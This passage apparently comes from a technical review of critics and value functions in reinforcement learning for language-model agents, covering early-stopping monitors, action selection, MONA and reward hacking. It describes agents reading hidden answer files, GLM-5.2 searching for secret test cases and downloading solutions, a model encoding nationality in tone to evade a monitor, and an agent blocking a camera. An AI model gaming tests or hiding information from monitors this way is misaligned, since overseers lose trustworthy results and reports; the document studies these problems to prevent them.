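Gao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how a method with a critic affects errors. Their method, WM-PPO, trains a second model to predict the results of several possible actions, has the critic value those predictions, and makes the higher-valued actions more likely. On household tasks where the agent has to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away, agents trained with WM-PPO put the object away too early in 17% of episodes, against 41% for ordinary PPO with about as much experience. On multi-step science tasks, they committed to an answer too early in 22.0% of episodes, against 28.7%. PPO also learned the right order for the household tasks with about 50% more experience, so WM-PPO's advantage there was mainly faster learning. The main results are for one attempt per task, so they don't measure how consistently the agent succeeds across repeated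 attempts.

*VinePPO* had higher test accuracy at equal training accuracy, which suggests that finer credit assignment helps on new tasks. Reducing wasted steps doesn't guarantee better performance on them. A version of DeLoop trained on several kinds of task reduced the share of AppWorld runs with loops from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%.

### Stopping a run or asking for help

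Developers normally discard the critic after training and deploy only the policy. Training may have taught the policy when to change course, but it has no explicit estimate of its chance of success. If the deployed agent kept such an estimate, it could use the early judgment that Sutskever describes to guide its work.

An agent can use a value function to stop runs that are unlikely to succeed. Continuing is worthwhile if the predicted chance of success, multiplied by what a success is worth, exceeds the cost of finishing. If a solved task is worth $10 and finishing would cost $1, the agent should stop only when its chance of success falls below 10%. This calculation needs calibrated predictions, not just a good ranking of runs.

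In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on finished coding runs to predict failure from the step number and the last three actions and results. The resulting monitor checks a run at its fifth tool call and every third call after that. They set its threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration set, then replayed complete runs to see what stopping early would have saved.

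| Tasks and agent | Successes kept | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | −30.6% |

In the first row, the monitor caught only 5% of the failures. In the third, it stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, far above the 5% target, so the threshold did not carry over to harder tasks. Cost per solved task does not show this loss, which matters to anyone who needed those repairs. The monitor's predictions were only modestly accurate, with an AUC of 0.62 in the first setting. Claude Opus 5 judged the Sonnet runs on SWE-bench Verified more accurately, with an AUC of 0.75, but its checks raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

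In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters and a value head. It learned from final results and from how many of the failing tests each intermediate version of the code had fixed. With a target of stopping 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6–20.4% of tokens across four agents. For the agent with the largest saving, a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%, more than half as much.

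They also tried restarting the stopped runs, with a looser target of 25%. Restarting from scratch raised success only from 66.6% to 66.8%, because the new attempts did little more than replace the successes that false alarms had interrupted. When the agent could inspect the old attempt's edits and use or ignore them, success rose to 71.8%. This is a clear gain in average success, but it takes extra computation, and success on repeated attempts at the same task could have changed by a different amount.

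A low value could also prompt the agent to ask a person or a stronger model for help. That decision needs a second estimate, because the value only gives the agent's own chance of success. If that chance is 0.2, help is worth a lot when the helper's chance is 0.8 but very little when it is 0.25. Wang and colleagues mention handing stopped runs to a stronger model but studied restarts with the same one. *Stop Going in Circles* proposes the simpler trigger of switching when the agent starts repeating itself.

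None of these monitors checks whether the success it predicts is genuine, so a run on course to pass by reward hacking would appear to be going well.

### Choosing among candidate actions

An agent with a value estimate can also propose several actions and take the one with the highest estimated value. *QLASS* does this with a Q-function trained on trees of earlier attempts. On household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, its average reward was 82.8, against 67.2 for the same 7-billion-parameter agent without the Q-function. Making six complete attempts and keeping the one with the highest true final reward scored only 69.4. In one example, the ordinary agent finished its task and then opened and closed a fridge until it ran out of steps, while the Q-function gave closing the fridge a value of 0.10. These results are for Llama-2, a model from 2023, and the paper did not measure success on every attempt.

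Picking the action with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that action's value. Suppose four actions each have a true value of 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the four estimates averages about 0.60, although the chosen action still succeeds half the time. With 16 actions, the average rises to about 0.68. Because the overestimate grows with the number of actions considered, a monitor that uses the chosen action's value to decide when to stop a run will stop too few runs.

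An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value can choose badly when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose a familiar command has a true value of 0.55 and the critic estimates it exactly. Three unusual commands are each worth 0.45, and the critic's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. The agent then picks one of the unusual commands 58% of the time, even though they are worse and the critic was trained on few examples of them. The average loss in value is 0.06, which understates the harm if the unusual command deletes files.

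The training targets in *QLASS* can contain a similar error. The target for an action uses the best result among the branches after it. If four branches each succeed half the time, at least one succeeds in 94% of cases, so the target is usually 1 even though the policy's value is 0.5. The higher target is reasonable if the agent can find the successful branch again, but not if that branch succeeded by luck.

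A second critic trained on different episodes can correct the overconfidence. The agent chooses an action with one critic and reads its value from the other, whose errors did not influence the choice. If the two critics' errors are independent, the second estimate averages 0.5 in the example with four equal actions. The agent can also guard against errors by following the critic only when the gap between its estimates is large. Gao and colleagues tested a critic that ranked 57% of pairs of actions correctly overall, but 71% in the quarter with the largest gaps. It was right on 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success in all three continuations and the other in none.

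An agent may not need to keep the critic once its policy has been trained on the critic's choices. Gao and colleagues repeated their test of choosing among four actions, using predicted next states instead of real ones, and the agent succeeded in 66.4% of games. They then trained the policy once on choices made this way, and its success rate on its own rose from 57.1% to 65.3%.

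## Critics, reward hacking and how far back credit reaches

A critic trained on a faulty reward reproduces the faults in its predictions. If an agent can pass the tests by reading a hidden file of answers, an accurate critic gives credit both for finding the file and for the steps that led towards it.

### Credit for finding an answer file

Suppose the coding agent has a 0.4 chance of passing the tests by fixing the bug. The expected outputs are in a file outside the project, where the agent has no reason to look. Opening the file raises its chance of passing to 0.9, because it can usually write code that returns those outputs without fixing the bug. Early in training, the agent lists the outside folder in about 1% of episodes, and when it does, it then opens the file 30% of the time. The value after listing the folder is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

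| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit from an accurate critic (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the outside folder | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Opens the answer file | 0.55 | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| Writes code that returns the stored answers | 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.08 |
| Runs the tests, which pass | 0.98 | 1 | +0.02 |

Listing a folder is harmless, but it gets credit for what tends to follow. As the hack becomes a habit, the credit moves to earlier steps. Once the agent opens the file 90% of the time after listing the folder, the value after listing is 0.85, so listing gets +0.45 and opening the file only +0.05. A developer looking for suspicious jumps in value would find the largest one where the agent lists the folder.

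A group baseline doesn't prevent the agent from learning the hack. If the group's average is 0.4, all four steps get +0.6 in this episode. Early in training, 55% of the episodes in which the agent lists the folder end in a pass, so listing gets +0.15 on average with either method. With one score per episode, it takes about 44 such episodes before an average of +0.15 is twice its standard error, while an accurate critic gives +0.15 every time. With a good critic, the agent could therefore learn the hack from fewer episodes, just as it could a useful skill.

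### Do value estimates resist reward hacking?

Shan and colleagues, who developed GenAC, argue that value estimates are "resistant to reward hacking" and tolerate imperfect models because a value estimate acts as a baseline and so leaves the training objective unchanged on average. By contrast, they consider process reward models very easy to hack.

The claim holds for one kind of hacking, in which the policy learns to write text that the critic overrates. Suppose the critic predicts a 0.9 chance of success whenever the agent has just written that all the tests should now pass, although the true chance is 0.5 before and after the sentence. At λ = 1, the sentence's advantage still averages zero, because later predictions cancel. The overestimate lowers the advantage of the agent's next action by 0.4, but like any baseline error, this only adds noise.

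When λ is below 1, later predictions enter the advantage and the protection is only partial. If the overestimate of 0.4 lasts for m tokens after the sentence, the sentence's last token gets an undeserved credit of

0.4 × (1 − λᵐ)

If the critic overvalues a sentence by 0.4 and the error lasts 100 tokens, the sentence gets almost the full 0.4 as extra advantage at λ = 0.95 per token, and about 0.07 at λ = 0.998. Training then makes the sentence more common, even though it doesn't help pass the tests.

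The error should shrink if the critic trains on observed rewards, because as the agent writes the sentence more often, the critic trains on more episodes in which its prediction of 0.9 was wrong. A process reward model that stays fixed during training isn't corrected this way, so Shan and colleagues are right that a critic has an advantage here.

However, no choice of λ fixes a faulty reward. In the answer-file example, the critic makes no errors, and opening the file has a true advantage of +0.35 under the reward the developer chose.

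Step scores that the developer adds to the reward can create a new problem. If a process reward model gives 0.1 for every confident progress report, ten reports add up to the same reward as passing the tests. The objective is now the total of all these rewards, so even a perfect critic would encourage more reports, because it would correctly predict the reward they bring. Potential-based bonuses avoid this, but most step scores do not have that form. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes the general problem as a reward function that mixes what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it, as when a developer wants working code but rewards progress reports.

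Unlike a critic, step scores can also add information. A judge that recognises the answer file can penalise the agent for opening it, whereas a critic trained only on test results cannot distinguish a pass obtained that way from any other.

### Shortcuts in GLM-5.2's training

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, ran into reward hacking when it trained GLM-5.2 on coding tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model's shortcuts included downloading solutions from GitHub, searching the file system for hidden evaluation files, and chaining commands to find secret test cases and feed them into a script that produced the solution. GLM-5.2 took such shortcuts more often than GLM-5.1, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

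Z.ai added a rule-based filter that flags suspicious tool calls and a language model that judges the intent behind each flagged call. If the model classifies a call as a shortcut, the system blocks only that call, returns dummy data, and lets the episode continue. The Decoder reports that this avoids abandoning episodes, because doing so could make training unstable.

Blocking the call also changes what a critic learns. In the answer-file example, if the system blocked every attempt to read the file, the chance of passing would stay at 0.4 and listing the folder would get no credit. If it blocked four attempts in five, the value would average 0.5 after an attempt and 0.43 after listing, so listing would still get a credit of +0.03. A way of reading the file that always got past the filter would still have a value of 0.9, and training would favour it over the ways that the filter catches.

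Nothing shows that the critic caused the increase in hacking. Z.ai switched from GRPO to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, but the model also trained on longer tasks and was more capable than its predecessor, which gave it more chances to find shortcuts and more skill in using them. GRPO would have reinforced the same shortcuts. Separating these causes would require training the same model in the same environments with and without a critic, and counting the hacking attempts in each case.

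### MONA

Filters and judges depend on somebody recognising the shortcut. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a method for cases where nobody does. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It stops credit from flowing back from later results, and uses an overseer's forecast in its place. The two objectives for an action a in state s are

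Ordinary RL: reward for a + expected value of the next state

MONA: reward for a + overseer's approval of a

The overseer, which can be a person or a model, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what the action led to. For training, the developer cuts each episode into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient method.

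In the answer-file example, an overseer who sees no use in listing the outside folder gives that step no approval, and the later pass adds nothing to the step's credit. The overseer doesn't have to know that the file exists.

Setting λ = 0 does not limit how far back credit reaches, because the critic's next prediction already includes all expected later reward. Lowering the discount factor γ does, but only gradually. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still has 35% of its full weight.

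MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues define as undesired strategies in which at least two steps are each necessary for the high return. They prove that an agent trained for the MONA objective has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action itself.

### The MONA experiments

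In all three main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards for each step and varied only how far back credit reached.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mostly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. With ordinary training, the model also got credit for the tests when its code passed them, so it learned to write easy ones. After about 500 updates, it answered a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, whose input list was already sorted, and code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on separate tests of whether the code worked. This pattern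 held across ten random seeds.

The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to show any improvement. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence about incentives than about how often such hacks arise in normal training.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised an application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

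Ordinary training raised the model's score above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. The model had learned to describe applicants of one nationality more favourably than those of the other, and to infer the decision from the tone. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. With MONA, the score stayed near 0.4 and the swap made no difference.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think its earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly, so the monitor's penalty probably did not cause the hiding.

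The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for double the reward. An agent that planned only one step ahead and followed the overseer's approval did the intended task. The further ahead it planned, the more likely it was to block the camera. When MONA training started from a neural-network policy that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to stop blocking it, so the method does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

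### Values that come from an overseer

MONA still uses value functions. In Camera Dropbox, the approval was the value function of a policy that does the intended task, calculated with a reward that penalises the second box. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value function of an optimal policy. But that policy is optimal only for a given reward, so the hack would return if a developer used an accurate critic for the faulty reward as the overseer.

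They tested something close to this on the loan applications. Instead of having a model judge the summary, they had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from it and used the resulting reward as approval. The model in training learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. This kind of approval is a Monte Carlo estimate of value, similar to those VinePPO and ProVer use to assign credit. Such estimates predict the reward better than an overseer's guess does, so they bring back the hack when the reward is wrong.

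A critic trained on one-step episodes is harmless in this respect, because it predicts only the reward and approval for the current step. The programming experiment trained a separate value model alongside the policy.

### The cost of short-sighted training

MONA gives up most of the benefit of a critic. In a 64-turn software repair, an early action that proves useful 40 turns later gets credit for that only if the overseer foresaw it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. The agent can still become better than its overseer at carrying out a task, since evaluating a plan is often easier than producing one.

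MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming environment, the model could, in one step, write code that returns a stored answer for each expected input. The developer therefore has to choose steps small enough to evaluate. An intermediate version lets credit flow back only a few steps. In a harder version of Camera Dropbox, where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, the researchers could let credit flow back further before the hack appeared. But in practice, a developer doesn't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes.

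The paper advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most reward hacks and correct the reward. Z.ai's filter follows this detect-and-correct approach. The paper also warned that training against a weak monitor can select for behaviour the monitor misses, and compared this to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

Byrnes (2023) discussed the idea under an older name in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. One of the main ingredients he listed was that it is not meant to be a complete solution to safety. Farquhar and colleagues agree, and add that a model may still hack because of what it learned elsewhere, even when the incentive is removed.

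The main open problem is where the approval should come from. Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval with a learned one in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Two simple classifiers predicted the probabilities of intended behaviour and of hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two probabilities.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
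| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original experiment's published data. The agent trained with learned approval did not hack, but it also rarely did the task, so it may have learned too little to know how to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, mostly with one random seed per setting, compared with about a million steps in the original. Longer training could teach the agent to do the task or to hack.

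### What the trained agent aims at

An agent that has learned to open answer files might be pursuing a high score, or it might just have a habit of looking for answers. The two would behave alike in training, but on a task that nobody scores, only the agent with the habit would still look for the file.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents are more likely to learn something like a habit of doing what was rewarded than to seek reward itself. Reward reinforces whatever the agent was computing when it acted well, which need not include any thought of reward. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a reward button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the AI's tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the AI later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because its training hasn't made it care about the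 button.

Turner rejects the common reply that training must produce reward-seeking agents because it selects for high reward. He argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects to the same degree.

Turner's argument allows for agents that hack. He disputes the idea that agents would choose the reward if they had to choose between getting it and doing the task. GLM-5.2's downloads from GitHub are compatible with his view, since training can strengthen a habit of fetching solutions as easily as a habit of collecting rubbish.

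A note added in 2023 limits Turner's essay to model-free policy gradients such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without having it plan over a model of the world. These include SAO, CompactionRL and most other methods for language-model agents. PPO still belongs in this category when it uses a critic, because the critic only affects the size and direction of the updates and the developer discards it after training. The essay contrasts these methods with value iteration, which spreads a distant reward back through a table of values until the agent heads for that reward from any state. This requires the table to cover every state and action, and Turner thinks no real agent will explore that thoroughly.

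The essay also leaves open how pretraining affects its argument. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and scores, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. The online post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

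Steven Byrnes considers a different kind of system, in which the agent uses a learned value function to choose among possible plans while it acts. Such an agent pursues whatever its value function currently rates highly, and Byrnes agrees with Turner that it doesn't necessarily plan to maximise future reward. The value function is learned from past rewards, so it can differ from the reward itself and from what the developer wanted, especially in situations unlike those in training. Any such difference directly affects what the agent tries to do.

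The answer-file example shows why it matters whether the agent keeps its critic. Early in training, the policy alone lists the outside folder 1% of the time. Suppose the developer stops training there and has the agent sample four candidate actions and take the one with the highest value. Listing the folder leads to a value of 0.55, compared with about 0.40 for honest work, so the agent lists it whenever it is among the candidates, or about 4% of the time. A planner that considered every available command would list the folder every time. It would also list such folders on new tasks with no answer file if the value function still rated them highly.

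QLASS and the agent that Gao and colleagues tested with four candidates are simple versions of this design that look only one action ahead. An agent that plans over many steps can examine far more possibilities, which makes it more likely to pick an overrated one.
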